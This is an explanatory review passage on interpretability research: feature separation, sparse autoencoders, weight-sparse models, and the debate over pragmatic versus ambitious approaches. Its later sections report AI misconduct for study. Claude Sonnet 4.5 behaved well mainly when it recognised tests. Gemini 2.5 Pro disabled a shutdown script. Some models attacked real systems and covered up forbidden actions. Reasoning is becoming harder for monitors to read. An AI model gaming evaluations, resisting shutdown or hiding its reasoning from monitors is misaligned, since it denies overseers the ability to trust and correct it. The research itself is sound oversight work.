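Softmax turns a list of values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. Multiplying each value by its share leaves the pattern (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. This multiplication therefore weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature on one neuron.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. After the researchers added a LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size, and training was less than 1% slower.

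To measure readability, the researchers examined each neuron for a minute or two without knowing which model it came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest, which had 64.

The LayerNorm may have let superposition back in, even though the model seemed to become more readable with almost no loss of performance. If SoLU shrinks a whole pattern of activations, the LayerNorm enlarges it again, so features spread over many neurons can still reach later layers. These features pass through SoLU as weak activations, which the readability test ignored. In an informal check of a neuron for the words "left" and "right", weak activations on unrelated text were much more common after the LayerNorm than before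 it, which supports this explanation.

Elhage and colleagues regard the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. They also warn that the clear neurons could give people a false sense of understanding every feature. They later became more pessimistic about their readability measure, because a neuron that has one meaning when strongly active may have others when weakly active.

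### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave up much more to separate features more thoroughly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily share a concept with many others.

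The researchers measured readability by the size of the circuit that performs a task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a quoted text. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average activation while keeping the loss at 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. They counted the connections that remained. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model (one without the forced zeros) that predicted Python code equally well.

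Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, a difference that comparing them at equal loss doesn't show. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Gao and colleagues have had difficulty preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

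In return, the researchers could follow some computations from start to finish. The quotation-mark circuit, for example, has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the quote type to the place where the quotation has to close.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and understanding the circuit also led them to the same failure in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

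The researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. In harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several neurons. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in dense models.

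Gao and colleagues also tried to shift the extra computation from users to overseers. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A developer could in principle deploy the dense model, which takes less computation to run, and use the sparse one only for inspection. So far, the method has worked on two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

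### Does monosemanticity hurt or help performance?

Some researchers doubt that there is a trade-off between readability and performance. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposed that larger models do better partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic, and introduced a training method that suppresses such neurons. In response, *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) found that this pattern did not hold across models. It also found that monosemanticity was associated with better results when models learned from human preferences, and that training features to be less correlated improved those results. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reported that monosemantic features made classifiers more robust to noisy data and better at learning from few examples.

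These findings don't refute the capacity argument, which concerns how well a network of fixed size predicts when it has plenty of data. Features that slightly reduce accuracy there could still help when labels are scarce or wrong, as sparse learners did in the experiments by Ng and by Lachapelle and colleagues. The studies also use proxies for monosemanticity. Uncorrelated features, for example, need not be readable, since principal components are uncorrelated but often hard to interpret.

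An earlier study, *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (Liu, Thermos and colleagues, 2021), examined models that represent an image's layout separately from its appearance. It found that an intermediate amount of separation was best. In models for translating images, outlining objects and estimating poses, relaxing the constraints that enforce separation often improved performance, as long as the constraints on appearance that mattered for the task stayed in place. Forcing more separation could also make the layout code less interpretable.

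### Splitting neurons without changing the model

Extracting features after training avoids making the model itself perform worse, but sparse autoencoders lose information when they reconstruct its activations. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in DINOv2, an image model, by replacing its activations with each method's reconstruction and testing how well it still classified photographs. They also scored how similar the images that most strongly activated each unit were to each other, and how well a one-concept description predicted the unit's activity on all images.

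| Method | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Standard SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

Among the SAEs in the table, only JumpReLU kept the model's full accuracy, and its units were less coherent than the original neurons. The loss of accuracy affects users only if the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. If people use the SAE only to inspect the model, the loss indicates how much of the model's computation they can't see.

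DUNE avoids the loss by splitting each neuron into parts that add up to the original. It first collects the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly. For each region, it multiplies every incoming signal by its weight to measure how much that signal contributed to the activation. It then groups regions with similar contributions and creates one subunit for each group. If a signal matters mainly to one group, that group's subunit gets the signal's whole weight. If no group clearly dominates, the subunits share the weight equally.

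Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 3, 1) on three signals: one for dogs, one for violins and one that occurs with both. DUNE could split it into a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). A dog picture with signals (1, 0, 1) gives 3 in the original neuron and 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 in the subunits. The sums match for every input, so the split cannot change the model's predictions.

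However, any division of the weights that adds up to the originals, even a random one, would preserve the predictions equally well, so preserving them perfectly doesn't show that DUNE has found the right concepts. The evidence for that is its readability scores and a steering test in which the researchers removed an object, such as a cake, from a model's image captions. Editing DUNE's subunits disturbed the rest of the caption less than editing the original neurons or the latents of four SAEs.

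DUNE has drawbacks for the overseer too. Different neurons can produce duplicate subunits, and removing the duplicates would make the match inexact. The subunits are also active on most inputs, often weakly or negatively, so an inspector can't read a short list of active features as they could with an SAE. But DUNE takes only slightly longer to run than a standard SAE, and its units were more similar across repeated runs than the SAEs' units were.

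### Goodfire's claim that networks are already readable

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had been trying to untangle networks that were mostly not tangled. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had co-authored *Zoom In*, which helped persuade the field that polysemantic neurons were an obstacle.

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for examining it. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata applied these changes to InceptionV1, without altering its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If this is right, the same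 design changes can improve both learning and readability.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network has separate neurons for different kinds. Under the capacity argument, the smaller networks should have combined unrelated concepts instead. If Cammarata's report is right, a small network still loses detail, but in a way that people can understand.

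On this account, most neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings started with one meaning, which then broadened. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, gives another of Cammarata's examples, a famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars and may be detecting a V shape common to both. But someone who knows only that a neuron detects V shapes can't tell whether it is responding to a cat or a car.

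In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, because each can have its own function. About 90% of these sides had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

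The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and tools differ. Cammarata also cautions that the 90% depends on the cutoff below which the researcher ignores activations, and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide and advises against optimizing it.

### What removing weak activations shows

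Tigges and colleagues tested in November whether weak activations matter much. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, or experts. For each token in each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

They also replaced each neuron's strong activations with values predicted from their written description of it. This reversed 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most the procedure could reverse. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

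This experiment addresses the problem that undermined the SoLU result, which was that features could have been hidden in the weak activations. A 2.9% rise in loss suggests that most of what the model uses is outside those activations. But the rise may not be trivial. In the SoLU experiments, changing the loss by 0.01 was roughly equivalent to changing the model's size by 5%. If a similar conversion held here and the model's loss were about 2, a 2.9% rise would be like making the model about a quarter smaller. The models are very different, so this is only a rough guide.

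Average loss is also a poor measure of rare features, which barely affect it but may matter most to an auditor. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes the related point that interpretability research was originally meant to explain and anticipate problems in unexpected situations.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the result on 23 open models. Goodfire had left untouched one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the share that the model kept rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduced the share needed to 12%, for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

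Larger models needed more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, nobody could read them all for each token.

An overseer who wants to explain one behaviour may need far fewer features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents, and they used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular outputs. On this evidence, SAE dictionaries do not generally offer shorter descriptions to make up for the extra work they require.

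Other researchers question how much Goodfire's findings change. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts called the October essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports his view that the work uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This matters because a dangerous behaviour may depend on a combination of harmless features, as in the insecure-code example.

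### How much benefit each price requires

If Goodfire is right, ordinary models already have readable units, and even a small benefit, perhaps finding one flaw in a training set, would justify using them. Neuron-based auditing would need no dictionary, and developers would have little reason to train models specially to separate features. People would still have to work out how the units fit together, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

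If readable features require a separate tool, the tool must help the overseer enough to justify the cost of building and running it, and it must beat cheaper methods such as probes and prompting. This is harder for an SAE than for DUNE, because an SAE also leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. But developers can use the tool only for the models and occasions that warrant the expense, and it doesn't make the model worse for users.

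At present prices, only an enormous benefit would justify building in separation. For a model that costs $10 million to train, a 1% slowdown adds $100,000, while a 100-fold increase in computing power raises the cost to $1 billion. Few developers would pay that for easier inspection. Weight-sparse training makes more sense for small models that researchers want to study, because a discovery such as the bracket-counting error may also apply to the ordinary models people use.

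## How should weak results affect what interpretability researchers work on?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then made them a lower priority in March 2025. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts, but in December 2026 it announced a shift towards problems that safety researchers face now. Some researchers think such teams are giving up too early on the most valuable goal, and others doubt that anyone could reach it. Much of the disagreement is about how much researchers can conclude from a failed test.

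### Benchmarks as goals and as checks

Some benchmarks measure something people want for its own sake. A company that needs to detect harmful requests should use whichever method detects them best, even if nobody understands how it works. Other benchmarks test researchers' claims to understand a model. For example, researchers who claim that a latent represents French can predict that switching it off will make the model worse at French. Although nobody wants a model that is worse at French, a failed prediction would count against their claim.

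A scientist who doesn't care about performance still needs such checks, because a wrong explanation can look convincing. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The maps often looked sensible, but they barely changed when researchers set layers of the classifier to random values, which suggests they had never shown what the classifier had learned.

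DeepMind's team found that it had learned little from its own measures of progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how SAE designs improved at reconstructing activations with a given number of active latents. A perfect reconstruction would have been informative, but nobody knew how a slightly smaller error would affect what people could do with an SAE. The team learned far more when it predicted that classifiers built on a few readable latents would generalize better and found that they mostly didn't.

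Nanda and colleagues call a test like this a proxy task, meaning an objective task on today's models that stands in for a more distant goal. They choose one by asking whether success would make them more confident of progress towards that goal. If the proxy is a badly chosen benchmark, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

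A method can also fail at a practical task without being wrong about the model, as Marks argued about the harmful-intent experiment. A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gave reasons why even an ideal SAE could lose such a test. The model might not represent the relevant concept at the layer under test, or the concept might combine more features than a small classifier could use. A classifier trained on raw activations can instead add up many weakly related signals. These experiments are therefore a fair test of whether SAEs are useful in a monitor, but a poor check of whether they have found the model's own features.

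According to Nanda and colleagues, researchers who propose a method must compare it with baselines, while those who explain a phenomenon mainly need to make non-trivial predictions that turn out to be true. But these predictions also need a baseline, because if someone who had read only the conversation could have made the same prediction, its success is not evidence that looking inside the model helped. Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison by giving some agents only a conversation and others an interpretability tool as well.

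### How much four failures should lower confidence

When Smith and colleagues explained DeepMind's decision in March 2025, they cited four disappointing projects: their own work on harmful requests, the tests of classifiers by Kantamneni and colleagues, the steering tests by Wu and colleagues, and work by Farrell and colleagues on making models forget dangerous knowledge. They did not regard any single failure as strong evidence, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. But they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding tasks where SAEs beat the baselines should not be so hard.

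An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a researcher starts out 40% confident that a method is a large advance. A large advance would beat the baseline in half of all tests, and any other method would do so in a tenth of them. If the method fails four independent tests, the probability that it is a large advance becomes

(0.4 × 0.5⁴) / (0.4 × 0.5⁴ + 0.6 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.06

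If the tests suit the method poorly, so that even a large advance would win only 15% of them, the same four failures lower the probability only to about 35%.

| Failures so far | Large advance would win 50% of tests | Large advance would win 15% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 27% | 39% |
| 2 | 17% | 37% |
| 3 | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 6% | 35% |

A researcher who thinks it equally likely that all four tests suit the method well or that all four suit it poorly should end up at about 23%.

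Failures are also weaker evidence if they share a cause. At least three of the four projects used Google's Gemma 2 models, and two of those relied mainly on dictionaries from the same public collection. If one flaw in those dictionaries explained every failure, four failures would be no stronger evidence than one, and the probability would fall only to 27%.

Defenders of SAEs can't easily dismiss the classifier tests as unsuitable, because the researchers chose conditions in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. But the tests measured whether SAEs help with concepts that someone has already named, so they are strong evidence against a large advance on that task and much weaker evidence about searches for unknown problems. The AuditBench results, in which SAEs gave auditors little benefit, are more relevant to such searches.

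A later success should raise confidence again, but by less if the baseline is weak. In the example, winning a fifth well-suited test would raise the probability from 6% to 24%. If the baseline were so weak that a large advance would beat it 60% of the time and any other method 50% of the time, a win would raise the probability only to about 7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several apparent wins that disappeared. For example, SAEs seemed to do better on some very noisy data sets when the researchers compared the best test scores, but when the researchers had to choose a method before seeing those scores, as a practitioner would, they could not reliably tell which method would do better.

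Some research may be worthwhile even if the chance of a large advance is only 6%. If such an advance would be worth 20 ordinary projects, a 6% chance of one is worth 1.2 ordinary projects, and a 35% chance is worth seven. This would justify a few people continuing at 6% and many more at 35%, provided their work affects whether the advance happens. Smith and colleagues similarly thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense while it seemed SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability. Once this looked unlikely, they thought the field was probably investing too much.

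### DeepMind's move to practical problems

Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool for investigating mysterious behaviour, and said they might return to SAE research if they found an important and tractable direction or if others made significant progress on the main faults. They advised people still working on SAEs to study known problems such as absorption, because they thought this was more valuable than making further small improvements in reconstruction and sparsity. They also planned to compare models before and after training and to study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

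By December 2025 the team had also given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It now chose problems whose solutions might help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most kinds of work. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this approach with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers found and subtracted a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

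Looking inside the model helped with this real oversight task, but the success didn't depend on a dictionary of separated features, and SAEs did no better than the simple steering vector. Nanda (2025) used the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for tying research to concrete tasks. Subtracting a direction could itself cause misbehaviour, so the 8% figure should be interpreted with care. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help rule that out.

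Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying simple methods first, even if they involve no interpretability. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning before trying anything more elaborate. The cause seemed to be confusion over instructions to both finish a set of math problems and allow the shutdown. Once they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Analyzing its activations would have taken more work and might not have revealed anything else.

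One objection is that people can rarely predict what basic science will be good for. A commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and they want part of the field to do it. But they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it.

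The comparison with Newton is a good argument against requiring a practical use in advance, but not against testing. Newton's theory accounted for the motions of planets and tides centuries before anyone used it to launch a satellite. Basic interpretability research likewise doesn't need a product or a safety application, as long as its explanations predict something that a rival explanation doesn't. Famous successes are also a biased sample, because people remember Darwin and forget most of the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere.

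*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, but other people judge them against methods that skip this work. The research that survives is then whatever beat the benchmark, which may not be what produced the most understanding. The post gives the example of natural language autoencoders, which can invent details and don't let anyone trace which part of an activation led to a particular statement.

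This kind of selection is a danger, but an overseer also bears the extra burden, so it is fair to count it when choosing a tool. For science, researchers can address the danger by testing understanding separately. Nanda and colleagues suggest audits for hidden goals as proxy tasks that test understanding. Even these can be misleading, for example when an auditor finds the goal by searching the training data. A better check would also require the auditor to predict what the model will do when researchers change a particular part of it.

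### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who helped develop the weight-sparse transformers, wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a personal reply to the pragmatic turn. The essay gives two main reasons for Gao's aim of fully understanding how neural networks work.

Gao first argues that understanding a model's mechanisms can settle questions that its behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming (pursuing its own goals while pretending to cooperate). Gao compares ordinary experiments on a model to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each run gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be wrong. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly and can expose several false assumptions at once.

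Gao also expects AGI to be very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing whether it will still work on a new kind of system than someone who has only seen it work, who would have little warning before it failed. This seems right in principle, but knowledge of mechanisms can be specific to one design, and Nanda and colleagues worry that discoveries in very small models may be quirks of those models. Gao's argument is therefore a reason to prefer explanations that researchers have already carried over from one kind of model to another, as they did with the bracket-counting error.

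DeepMind's team worries that ambitious research lacks feedback, but Gao thinks it has plenty. To test whether people understand a feature, researchers can predict its activity from a written explanation, put the predicted values into the running model and see whether the model performs as well as before. To test a circuit, they can replace everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation and see whether the behaviour persists. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao would measure progress by the strictest test a method can pass.

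Tigges and colleagues have since run a test of the first kind on neurons. Such tests check understanding and don't involve an overseer doing a task. A method could do well on them and still be too slow for an audit, so it would need to pass an oversight test before anyone relied on it for safety.

Gao also cites smaller circuits as a sign of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model identifies who receives something in a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the earlier researchers explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones to be easier to understand. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model on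 the scale of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. Such a model might reveal patterns that make larger models easier to study.

One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because a person can't hold every detail of a large model in mind. Even a perfect answer to one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model could overturn it. Some parts of a model also compensate when researchers switch others off, which makes even approximate arguments difficult. The commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious if Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable than those of other methods.

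That argument is strong against anyone who hopes to certify a model as safe, but weaker against Gao's comparison with a debugger, since programmers find faults without understanding every line of a program. Gao thinks full understanding is worth attempting, even though it may be impossible, because success would be so valuable.

Another commenter argued that simpler methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers train a model to score well on a probe, they also reward it for evading the probe. People who understand the cause of bad behaviour might be able to fix the cause instead. This is plausible but largely untested, and misalignment returned in the BLOCK-EM experiments, which suggests that it may be difficult.

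Nanda has become much more pessimistic than Gao. Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda reports that he now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Cammarata, by contrast, argues that the prospects are far better than people feared, because single neurons are already mostly readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. There may be money for ambitious research, then, but that isn't evidence that the research will succeed.

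Cammarata also gives a reason to check a programme's assumptions before building on them. *Zoom In* introduced superposition with a circuit that appeared to spread a car feature across dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, never saw another like it and knows of no other published example. Toy models provided other evidence for superposition, but searching for more such circuits in real networks would have taken little work compared with the years spent on dictionaries. If Cammarata is right, the weak results count mainly against SAEs, and much less against the idea that people can understand a network through its parts.

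### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the mechanistic approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field made a more basic mistake. They describe AI models as complex systems whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore recommend studying models from the top down.

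They support this with an argument about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, or about a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that if such compression were possible, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does. But an inspector usually wants to understand one decision, and a short explanation may be enough for that. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks, for example, had only nine connections. People could also collect many short explanations and use AI agents to search them, so nobody would have to remember them all.

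Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the general pattern but omits unusual cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous. SAEs have the same weakness, which matters most to an overseer who wants to rule out a problem.

They also argue that more than a decade of work has produced almost no returns. In one of their examples, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different data set. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task. The components they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

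Potts replies that interpretability has already led to many improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus designed a better image classifier by using a method for examining an existing one. The discovery of induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, led to better versions of a rival architecture. These examples rebut the claim that this research is never useful, but they mostly concern task performance and don't show that studying networks helps overseers. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, published after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, is better evidence that it does.

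Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering as an alternative, which involves identifying patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or weakening them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. The method resembles the probes and steering vectors that DeepMind's team now tries early on, so the two groups disagree more about how promising the mechanistic work was than about which tools to use.

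Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that safety research can make significant progress without mechanistic understanding. That is probably true, but some problems are hard to detect from a model's outputs alone. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped show how. A developer who looked only at the models' wrong answers could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

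### Anthropic's shift and less readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers now rely on reading it. Reading it takes little effort and is a strong baseline, as DeepMind's investigation of Gemini showed, but that baseline may be getting weaker. In the update on Anthropic's priorities, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

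Tools that read activations could become more valuable without getting any better if monitors that read a model's reasoning catch fewer bad actions. Suppose a reasoning monitor catches 90% of bad actions, an activation monitor catches 60%, and their misses are independent. The activation monitor then catches another 6% of all bad actions. If the reasoning monitor's rate falls to 50%, the activation monitor catches another 30%.

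Results from 2025 may therefore understate what such tools could add to oversight now. This applies equally to linear probes, so separated features would be worth adding only if they helped find thoughts that nobody knew to look for.

Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. These are natural questions for interpretability, and nobody designed the incidents to suit a particular method, but nobody knows the right answers in advance either. An investigator can check a proposed cause by removing it from the prompt or the training data and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

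Anthropic's team now gives more weight to work that could help safety researchers immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues to study how models think and generalize, but no longer only by breaking them into small components. This approach differs from Gao's programme mainly in timing. Lindsey argues that safety work already needs interpretability, but this need doesn't show whether full understanding is possible.

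DeepMind and Anthropic also use tests at different stages. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team explores an odd behaviour freely, with whatever tools are available. They say the team finds objective tasks most useful at the end, to confirm what it has learned. Nanda and colleagues think this approach has worked unusually well for that team, but they advise most researchers to set tighter limits.

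### Which tests and baselines to use, and when to stop

For research meant to help overseers, the most informative tests are tasks where separated features plausibly have an advantage but a simpler method could still do better. Researchers would learn little from more tests on classifying well-labelled examples, because probes already do that well. They would learn more from audits for unknown problems, especially if the people looking for the problems are not the ones who planted them. The audits should also include problems that arose by accident, since planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find.

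| Oversight task | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|
| Finding a hidden goal | The same auditor with conversation, varied text openings and, where available, a search of the training data |
| Detecting a known kind of harm | A linear probe trained on the same labels |
| Noticing thoughts a model does not write down | A monitor that reads its outputs and reasoning, and a probe trained on planted examples |
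| Changing a behaviour | Prompting, fine-tuning and a simple steering vector |
| Explaining an incident | An investigator who sees only the conversation and can try new prompts |

A new dictionary should also have to beat plain neurons, which Shone and Dunlap found steer behaviour about as well as trained methods without extra training. To measure how much the convenience of SAEs helps, audits should give every auditor the same amount of time, and some audits should have a short deadline.

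Researchers should decide before starting a project when they would stop it. Nanda and colleagues aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. If they see no signs of progress by then, they drop it or deliberately choose to continue, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. They advise against extending an exploration more than once if it still hasn't led to a useful test, but allow longer for work that is slow by nature, such as developing new architectures.

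A deadline is informative only if a good idea would probably show results by then. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being good, and a bad idea looks promising after two weeks 10% of the time. If a good idea would look promising 60% of the time, two weeks without progress lower its chance of being good to 10%. If a good idea would look promising only 15% of the time, the chance falls only to 19%. Two weeks may be enough to try an existing SAE on an audit, but researchers would learn almost nothing in that time about whether Gao's plan for an interpretable GPT-1 is good. A project like that needs intermediate checks, such as explaining more of a model's behaviour under a stricter test each year.

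A team that has stopped working on a method should also know what results would justify resuming. For SAEs, a reasonable condition would be clearly beating these baselines on at least two kinds of audit, using models from different developers. Until then, a few groups could keep working on the known faults of SAEs, while most researchers who want to help overseers could start from the task and use the simplest tool that works.
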